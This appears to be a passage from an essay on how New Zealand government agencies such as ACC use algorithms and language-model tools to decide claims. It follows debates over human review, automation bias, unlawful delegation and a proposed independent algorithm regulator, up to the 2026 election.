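The paper's example of a well-divided task is the claims system at ACC, which has run New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme since 1974. ACC receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. Until September 2018, staff had to process every claim. The paper was finished before the new system started, so it could praise only the design. ACC had also sought outside advice, and in its *Claims approval process* the chief operating officer cited positive feedback from a law and technology centre at Maclaurin's university.

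Suppose a physiotherapist lodges a claim for someone who sprained an ankle playing rugby. At the first of three checkpoints, the software looks for missing information and for claims, such as those for dental injuries, that a particular team handles. At the second, it searches the description for words such as "ruck" that suggest a type of accident. Maclaurin and his co-authors say that a claim the software cannot categorise goes to staff before any decision on cover. According to ACC's technical summary (2018), however, the categories are used mainly for statistics and injury prevention and play no part in approval, and staff fill in a missing category without delaying the decision.

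At the third checkpoint, a model built on 12 million past claims estimates the probability that ACC would accept a new claim. If the score is above a threshold, the system approves the claim. If it is just below, a second model estimates how complex and costly the claim is likely to be, and the system approves the simple ones because a closer look would not be worthwhile. The remaining claims and all those that score well below the threshold go to staff.

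The diagnosis counts for more than all the other inputs combined, which include the delay in lodging the claim and the past acceptance rate of the clinic or practitioner who lodged it. For very rare diagnoses, ACC set the weight at −1234.5, which is low enough to send any such claim to staff. One doubtful diagnosis also sends the whole claim to staff, as when a sprained ankle is listed alongside alcohol poisoning. After an audit found approvals for injuries that involved no outside force, ACC added "yawn" to the words that lower a score.

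Maclaurin and his co-authors think that barring the system from declining claims turned a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. A mistaken approval costs ACC money, while a mistaken refusal could leave an injured person without support. Staff spend their time on difficult claims, and nobody has to watch the software approve easy ones.

ACC's tests support this design. At a threshold that approved 90% of eligible diagnoses, the model accepted 115,558, and ACC later declined 409 of them, or 0.35%. Most of those reversals followed new information. The tests measure agreement with ACC's decisions, though, so they cannot show whether those decisions were right.

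Gavaghan and colleagues warn that even tools that only deliver benefits need to be accurate. An inaccurate tool can miss many people who need help, and making it generous enough to include them may cost too much. At ACC, a person considers any claim the software does not approve, so the main effect on the claimant is delay. But staff who once saw every claim now see mostly those the software did not approve, and they may come to treat a referral as a mark against the claimant. That would bring automation bias back into a system designed to avoid it. ACC said staff would assess these claims as they always had.

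ACC also tested for ethnic bias and found only minor differences. In the historical data, it had accepted 97.0% of Māori claims and 97.6% of European claims, so it had refused Māori claims a quarter more often (3.0% compared with 2.4%). In the model's results, the gap in acceptance rates shrank to 0.2 percentage points.

The system has since proved fast. ACC says on an undated page, *How we use algorithms to improve customer experience*, that it approves 92% of general cover claims automatically. According to its *Injury claim statistics*, ACC accepted 99% of new claims in 2025, 65% of them within a minute. The 99% figure excludes held and duplicate claims, so it may not be comparable with the earlier 96%. Complicated claims took 39 days on average, but these include claims for sexual violence and gradual injuries at work, which need investigation with or without software.

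ACC figures show that it refused 2,227 claims lodged in 2018 because the time for a decision had run out, and 9,136 of those lodged in 2025. The rise began before the software was introduced, and nothing in the figures links the two. Speed and acceptance rates do not show how many automatic approvals were mistaken. ACC had staff check approvals that scored just above the threshold, but said this was probably temporary.

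### The human in the loop as a "regulatory placebo"

A 2018 government survey of algorithms offered reassurance that no participating agency had described making a significant negative decision about someone without human oversight. Gavaghan and colleagues feared that such guarantees could become "regulatory placebos", which reassure the public without protecting anyone. A reviewer who approves everything adds no protection, and one who overrules a more accurate system makes its decisions worse. They still want a person involved where a system is unreliable, where important factors are hard to automate, or where a decision calls for discretion. They add that a right to human involvement is useless to people who do not know that a machine took part, so they should also have a right to be told.

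A newer ACC tool relies heavily on human review. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants*, reports that ACC began trialling a system called HICO in October 2025 and rolled it out in June 2026. HICO uses a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, to read medical notes, correspondence and transcripts of conversations with case managers. It flags people with minor injuries whose weekly compensation ACC might be able to stop. A case manager reviews each flagged claim and can ask a clinical advisor whether the injury still explains the person's symptoms. The earlier system could only help a claimant, whereas a flag from HICO can start a process that ends their payments. HICO also lacks the separation between staff and software that Maclaurin and his co-authors praised, because staff assess much the same question as the software and know what it has flagged.

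The trial fits one part of their argument, that people tend to catch the errors of a plainly unreliable tool. The first version of HICO flagged roughly 80% of claims for possible suspension, and human checks exposed the false positives. ACC eventually settled on a version that flagged about half.

Clinical advisors recommended suspension in about 15% of claims that staff reviewed manually, and in 23.5% with HICO. The tool may have found more claims that no longer qualified, or advisors may have deferred to it. The procedure also encouraged doubt about claims, because staff who referred one were told to say why they thought the incapacity was unrelated to the covered injury. ACC could distinguish between these explanations by attaching the same alert to some randomly chosen claims, sending them to advisors, and seeing how often they recommended suspension.

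Staff do not approve every flag. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) quotes an ACC deputy chief executive as saying that people make all the decisions and that half of about 2,100 flagged claims led to no change. In the other half, ACC increased, modified or suspended entitlements, but he could not say how many it had suspended. HICO's flags also cannot account for most of the recent rise in suspension letters, from 26,305 in 2024 to 68,147 in the first ten months of 2026. Even if every flagged claim had ended in suspension, those claims would account for about 3% of the 2026 letters. ACC says it now also sends the letter when a medical certificate expires.

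These figures show that reviewers sometimes disagree with HICO, but not whether they agree too readily in the other cases. ACC listed over-reliance by staff as a risk. A better measure would be how often ACC reverses HICO-related suspensions after claimants ask for a review.

The case also suggests that a reviewer may agree with a machine because the organisation wants that answer, a possibility the control problem leaves out. RNZ (2025) reported that ACC took a record 8,000 long-term claimants off its books in the year to June 2025 and aimed for 11,675 by the following June. Planted errors and attention training would do little about such pressure. Claimants also cannot challenge a tool they have not heard of, and the advocate Warren Forster told Bradley that thousands may not know AI played a part in their suspension.

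### When rubber-stamping becomes unlawful

Complacency can also make a government decision illegal. When Parliament gives a power to a minister or an official, that person must generally exercise it themselves unless legislation allows them to delegate it. Gavaghan and colleagues explain that improper delegation includes signing off someone else's advice without forming one's own view. A related fault is "fettering" a discretion, which means following a policy so rigidly that one no longer considers the case. An official who unthinkingly adopts an algorithm's result could commit either fault, even though a human signed the decision.

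Using software as one source of advice is lawful, but officials find it hardest to keep an independent view when the software is usually right. Buying a more accurate tool can therefore increase an agency's legal risk. Gavaghan and colleagues suggest that an agency may need express authority from Parliament to delegate to such a tool, and should seek it only once the tool performs better than humans. In 2019, three general New Zealand statutes already allowed delegation without a specific provision, provided it was in writing. The conference slides *Algorithmic decision-making and the control problem* (2019) quote Australia's Migration Act, which takes a more direct approach by letting the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions.

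Such authority would settle who may decide without ensuring that they decide well. Gavaghan and colleagues doubt that algorithms will outperform people where officials need real discretion, because nobody can foresee every case. Pressure to automate is still growing. According to the Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026), officials have defended using automated tools to make some benefit decisions.

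## A regulator for government algorithms

Explanations and human reviews deal with one decision at a time, so they would not show whether a tool was wrong twice as often about Māori as about everyone else. To catch such errors, Gavaghan and colleagues proposed an independent regulator that would examine government algorithms before agencies used them and keep checking them afterwards.

They started with government partly because a small country can change its own departments quickly, and partly to set an example. New Zealand had been early to adopt debit cards and online medical records, and rules that worked for its departments might later help other countries regulate Google or Facebook.

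A law that names a technology can fail in two ways, which the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls descriptive and normative disconnection. The technology may change until the definition no longer fits it, or people may put it to a use that the lawmakers never considered. A broad definition of predictive algorithms deals with the first problem. Gavaghan and colleagues want to deal with the second by having each new use of an old tool trigger a fresh review. Sending young offenders to boot camps based on the police screening form would have been such a use, but the proposed register would leave out the form because it covers only predictive algorithms.

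### The rights people already have

Section 23 of the Official Information Act 1982 lets people ask a public agency for the reasons behind a decision that affects them. The agency must answer in writing, give its findings on the important facts and, with a few exceptions, refer to the information it used. In the Vixen case, the High Court held that reasons must enable a reviewing body "to understand the process of thought" behind a conclusion. Maclaurin and his co-authors think no official could meet that standard if it were taken literally, though a clear account of the facts and rules that mattered would probably be enough.

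A tribunal applied a similar standard under the Privacy Act in 2018. Dr Naidu had applied for specialist medical training, and the Australasian College of Surgeons sent him a score sheet that reduced a referee's views to codes. He could not tell what the scores were out of or whether the college had weighted them. The tribunal ordered the college to provide "the key". Gavaghan and colleagues conclude that an agency with a complex model needs an additional system that produces explanations people can understand. People who deal with private companies have no right equivalent to section 23.

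All these rights depend on somebody using them. Many people do not know that an algorithm has assessed them, or lack the time and money to object. Those who do object may still fail. In a 2010 case about a fully automated transfer of data from a debt collector to a credit reporter, the Privacy Commissioner found a breach of the rule that personal information must be accurate. But the woman who complained could not show that the breach had harmed her, as the Act generally requires.

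Discrimination is even harder to see from a single file. RoC*RoI, the prison service's risk score, originally included ethnicity. In 2003 the Department of Corrections found that it could reduce that variable's effect to zero without losing accuracy by recalibrating the others, because they correlated so closely with ethnicity. A Māori offender who reads the list of inputs will therefore not see ethnicity on it, although the remaining inputs may carry much the same information. To find out whether the score is unfair, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes for whole groups.

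Suppose a fraud-detection tool wrongly flags six in every 100 Māori claimants and three in every 100 others. Officials could give each person flagged a truthful list of the factors that counted, and conscientiously review each file, without anyone noticing that the error rates differ. Courts are unlikely to make up for this, since a small country has few test cases and judges rule on the facts of each case. Journalists sometimes compare error rates, as the American newsroom ProPublica did for the risk tool COMPAS, but they need data on outcomes, and nobody obliges them to examine less newsworthy tools.

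### How a new tool would get approval

As a first safeguard, Gavaghan and colleagues want agencies to build their own algorithms or buy them on terms that let the public see the details, and to prefer suppliers that publish how their products work. In the New Zealand Law Foundation's *New Research finds Government AI use needs Guidelines and Regulator* (2019), Maclaurin said that New Zealand had tended to build its tools in-house, "which means we know how they work", and recommended that it continue doing so.

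If the Ministry of Social Development wanted a model that picks out school leavers who may need help to find work, it would first review the proposal itself. It already had a detailed questionnaire for such reviews, the Privacy, Human Rights and Ethics Framework, developed with Tim Dare of Auckland University. The project team would have to say who might gain or lose from the model, whether people had supplied their information for this purpose, whether the model would discriminate, and how the ministry would tell the people concerned. If the answers were not good enough, the team would revise the proposal and submit it again.

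The ministry would then send the regulator a report that rated the model's accuracy and covered privacy, human rights and transparency. If the regulator thought that the model posed no new risks, or that the ministry was managing them adequately, the ministry could go ahead. Otherwise the regulator could demand more information or impose conditions. In rare cases it could refuse permission to build, buy or use the model.

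Once in use, the model would go on a public-sector register, and the ministry would reassess it and report back every year or every three years, as the regulator required. Some harms appear only at this stage, for example when a model's decisions shape the data the ministry later uses to judge it. The regulator would also publish an annual report with the inputs and outputs of each registered algorithm, leaving out details that would help people game it.

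One weakness is that the regulator would start from the agency's account of its own tool. Gavaghan and colleagues suggest that the regulator's technical experts could validate a tool's accuracy. This would help, but they do not make it a step in the process. A single accuracy rating would not be enough either because, as they warn, errors can fall more heavily on some groups.

HICO, the system ACC uses to flag claimants whose weekly compensation it might stop, shows what the process could add and where it is out of date. Because HICO is new and can lead to the loss of income, it would have needed clearance before its 2026 rollout, and claimants could have found it on the register. But it relies on a commercial language model whose weights the supplier does not publish, so it would fail a strict reading of the procurement rule. A list of its inputs would contain little more than "medical notes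 and correspondence". For such a system, the regulator would have to run test cases and publish error rates.

Gavaghan and colleagues also call for wide consultation, especially with Māori and Pacific people, who are among those most likely to be affected by these tools. They say these groups will have insights that even well-meaning outsiders lack. The government's 2018 survey of its algorithms had found little, if any, evidence that agencies consulted the Māori whom their tools affected. Yet none of the eight steps in the proposed process requires consultation, so an agency could complete them all without speaking to anyone outside government, unless its internal questionnaire or the regulator required it. The law on assisted reproduction reserves places on an advisory committee for Māori members with expertise in customary values and for someone who can speak for consumers. Gavaghan and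 colleagues suggest similar membership for the new body, which would partly make up for the lack of required consultation.

### Light-touch and hard-edged regulators

A light-touch regulator would issue guidelines and answer requests for advice. It could also act as a trusted third party, examining a confidential system for people who are not allowed to see it, although this role would matter less if agencies avoided secret systems. Gavaghan and colleagues prefer a "relatively 'hard-edged'" body that can demand answers and refuse permission, though they do not settle its exact form.

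The rules for medicines and hazardous substances offer two models for such a body. A company that wants to sell a medicine in New Zealand must first satisfy the authorities that it is safe, effective and of good quality, and must afterwards report serious side effects. The law on hazardous substances covers only those that are explosive, flammable or toxic enough to reach a minimum level. These need approval and may have to meet further conditions. Gavaghan and colleagues see some merit in the second model for algorithms because it would let the regulator concentrate on the dangerous ones.

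David Parry, a computer scientist at Auckland University of Technology, preferred the medicines model. In the Science Media Centre's *Government use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 collection of outside experts' reactions, he said that the Otago report understated the risks. He wanted independent studies to prove that an algorithm works, followed by monitoring of its results and a right to stop it. He thought that nobody could assess these systems just by inspecting them and checking that they comply with rules.

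Parry is right that inspection cannot show whether a tool improves decisions, since an accurate risk score does not help if staff misread it. But a trial for every simple regression would be expensive, and trials on vulnerable people raise other problems, as the minister's refusal to let researchers test a child-welfare tool showed. The two models can be combined. A threshold would determine which tools need review, and those that could deprive someone of liberty or income would need a trial.

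The other experts were less specific. Amy Fletcher, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury, supported robust regulation and wanted better technical education for public servants and citizens. Benjamin Liu, a commercial lawyer at the University of Auckland, stressed the benefits, citing automatic passport gates and the use of facial recognition by police in New Delhi to trace 3,000 missing children in four days. He favoured applying current laws and making new ones when needed.

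Canada had meanwhile chosen a middle course, working through existing public-sector rules without creating a new regulator. Its directive on automated decisions requires federal agencies to publish an impact assessment, give notice that a system is in use, test it and offer people a way to challenge the result. The requirements are stricter for decisions with more serious effects, which range from brief and reversible to permanent.

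### Objections to a new body

Chris Reed, a legal scholar, argues that regulating AI is premature because a regulator needs principles for reducing risks and cannot have them until people know what the risks are. Gavaghan and colleagues reply that this may be true of AI in general but not of predictive algorithms in government, whose risks of inaccuracy, bias and secrecy are familiar. Their reply is convincing for tools like RoC*RoI, which had been in use for almost two decades. It is less convincing for language models, whose failures are harder to list in advance, although a regulator that reviews each tool regularly does not need a complete list.

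The House of Lords committee on AI thought existing regulators were best placed to deal with their own sectors. This objection is awkward for Gavaghan and colleagues, because one of their principles is to avoid overlapping regimes, and New Zealand already has a Privacy Commissioner and a Human Rights Commission. They reply that a government agency would have to deal with each regulator separately, that the extra work could overload the existing regulators, and that it is not clear that any of them has the expertise to test an algorithm for accuracy or bias.

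More money and staff could solve the last two problems without a new institution. Gavaghan and colleagues largely concede this, since they say the government could give the job and the resources to an existing body, as it did when it made the non-profit organisation Netsafe responsible for complaints about harmful online messages. Their argument depends on having a single body with the duty to examine every tool and the power to reject it, and much less on whether that body is new.

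### From the stocktake to the Algorithm Charter

In April 2018 the Otago group suggested that an oversight agency could publish a complete list of the government's predictive tools, according to the University of Otago's *Otago experts welcome invitation to work with Government on AI framework* (2018). That October, Statistics New Zealand and the Department of Internal Affairs published a stocktake of government agencies' algorithms.

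Maclaurin's group welcomed the stocktake, but he noted in a statement from the University of Otago (2018) that a list is very different from an audit. He found almost nothing in it on how accurate the algorithms were, what kinds of errors they made or whether error patterns differed between groups. He also asked whether an agency should use a tool that leaves the average person better off but makes a few people much worse off. The stocktake recommended a centre of excellence to advise the government. Maclaurin's colleague Alistair Knott wanted such a centre to evaluate every system for accuracy and bias, and to check whether the system could explain its decisions and whether staff were trained to use it.

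Maclaurin also co-signed a memorandum of understanding between his university and the Department of Internal Affairs, according to DX Talks. It covers research into the social, ethical and legal effects of AI. The memorandum gave the group a link to one of the departments responsible but no authority over any tool.

A new privacy bill gave Parliament a chance to act on automated decisions. Most submitters who discussed them wanted stronger protection. Ministry of Justice officials replied that human reviewers may defer to the algorithm, that explainable AI was still developing, and that some people thought audits more realistic than leaving individuals to complain. Maclaurin and his co-authors use the same points to argue for a regulator, but the officials treated them as reasons for further study and recommended no change to the bill.

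The Algorithm Charter followed in 2020. Agencies that sign it promise to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, include a Māori perspective, have their algorithms peer-reviewed for unintended effects, and give people a way to challenge the results. Much of this matches what the Otago group had asked for a year earlier. But signing is voluntary, and the charter gives no outside body the power to refuse a tool. Barraclough, in slides on New Zealand's AI policy, classes it as "extra-legal regulation" and points out that it was designed for predictive analytics, not large language models. The 2019 proposal was not designed for large language models either.

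### Generative AI and the "light touch"

Since 2023 Maclaurin has spoken publicly mostly about generative AI, which produces text and images. Eady interviewed him for *Machines of the future* around the end of March 2023, the week more than 1,000 people called for a pause in AI development. Maclaurin described the singularity as a "runaway acceleration in artificial intelligence" and said that people, including scientists, have a terrible record of predicting scientific progress. He still thought large-scale AI safety research was important, and saw great potential for benefit and harm long before any singularity. The article also says, apparently based on his comments, that ChatGPT could not plan and did not really care about the truth. The first point is now out of date because AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks.

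On 16 November 2023 he spoke to a Dunedin Rotary club. According to Tucker's summary for the club, he said that the use and regulation of AI were still at an early stage, and that AI would change jobs without necessarily replacing them all. In 2024, before speaking at a business summit in Dunedin, he told a reporter that "the genie is absolutely out of the bottle". According to the Otago Daily Times' *Firms need to discuss AI*, which calls him an emeritus professor, he said that people found AI useful for drudgery but were nervous about its reliability. He did not expect huge job losses in the short term. Around August 2024 he told the NZ Herald that an AI agent's work could be as simple as planning a holiday. These remarks are mainly advice to businesses and the public, and it is unclear from them whether he would apply the 2019 design to language models.

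The government had by then decided against new rules. In February 2024 Judith Collins, the minister in charge of digitising government, said that there would be "no extra regulation at this stage" (quoted by Barraclough). In 2025 the public service received its own AI framework and guidance on responsible use. *New Zealand releases its first AI strategy*, a summary by the law firm Duncan Cotterill, reports that the Government Chief Digital Officer appointed an expert advisory panel on 30 June and was developing an "assurance regime" with other agencies. The assurance regime is the government measure closest to the independent review that Gavaghan and colleagues proposed in 2019. But it belongs to a programme for increasing the use of AI in government, so the people who promote the tools would also be checking them.

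The national AI strategy of July 2025, *New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), is subtitled "Investing with confidence" and aims to speed up adoption by private firms. The Science Media Centre's *NZ’s first national AI strategy released* quotes its assessment that the country's use of AI "shows promise but requires acceleration". Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, explains in *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’* (2025) that ministers expected AI to raise productivity and add billions of dollars to the economy, and promised businesses that a "light touch" would not get in their way. Lensen disagrees with the strategy's suggestion that new legislation is unnecessary. Griffin, in *An AI nothingburger and X chief groks out*, quotes his call for "clear legislation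 and well-resourced enforcement mechanisms".

The wish to attract investment has little bearing on a regulator that would supervise only government agencies, though it is a reason to regulate private companies lightly. The better argument against such a regulator is that it would slow down the public service, and that argument has become more pressing. According to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?* (August 2026), the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced plans to cut another 8,700 public-service jobs and hoped that AI would help make up for them. But agencies that replace staff with software also have fewer people to notice its mistakes.

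In August 2025 more than twenty AI experts signed an open letter asking the government to regulate AI. The Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation* quotes authors and signatories, including Knott but not Maclaurin. Knott supported a national oversight body to coordinate legislation on how people use AI in New Zealand and to represent the country in international discussions. He did not want New Zealand to write its own law on how multinational companies develop AI. In a later comment to the Science Media Centre, he called for a government AI office and cited the 2019 recommendation as one of several similar earlier calls.

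AI regulation then became an issue in the 2026 election campaign. In August the Greens were the only party with an AI policy, a one-year moratorium on new consents for data centres. They later pledged to regulate AI (Otago Daily Times, *'We don't work for AI'*), and Labour promised an online safety regulator and rules for data centres (Otago Daily Times, *Labour pledges online safety regulator, rules for data centres*). Policing online safety is a different job from checking the risk scores that Corrections or ACC uses. Lensen's proposal is closer to the Otago one. About seven weeks before the vote, he called for a national AI institute with a mandate to oversee how New Zealand uses AI, in government and outside it (Tribe, 2026, *Should we put the brakes on AI?*).
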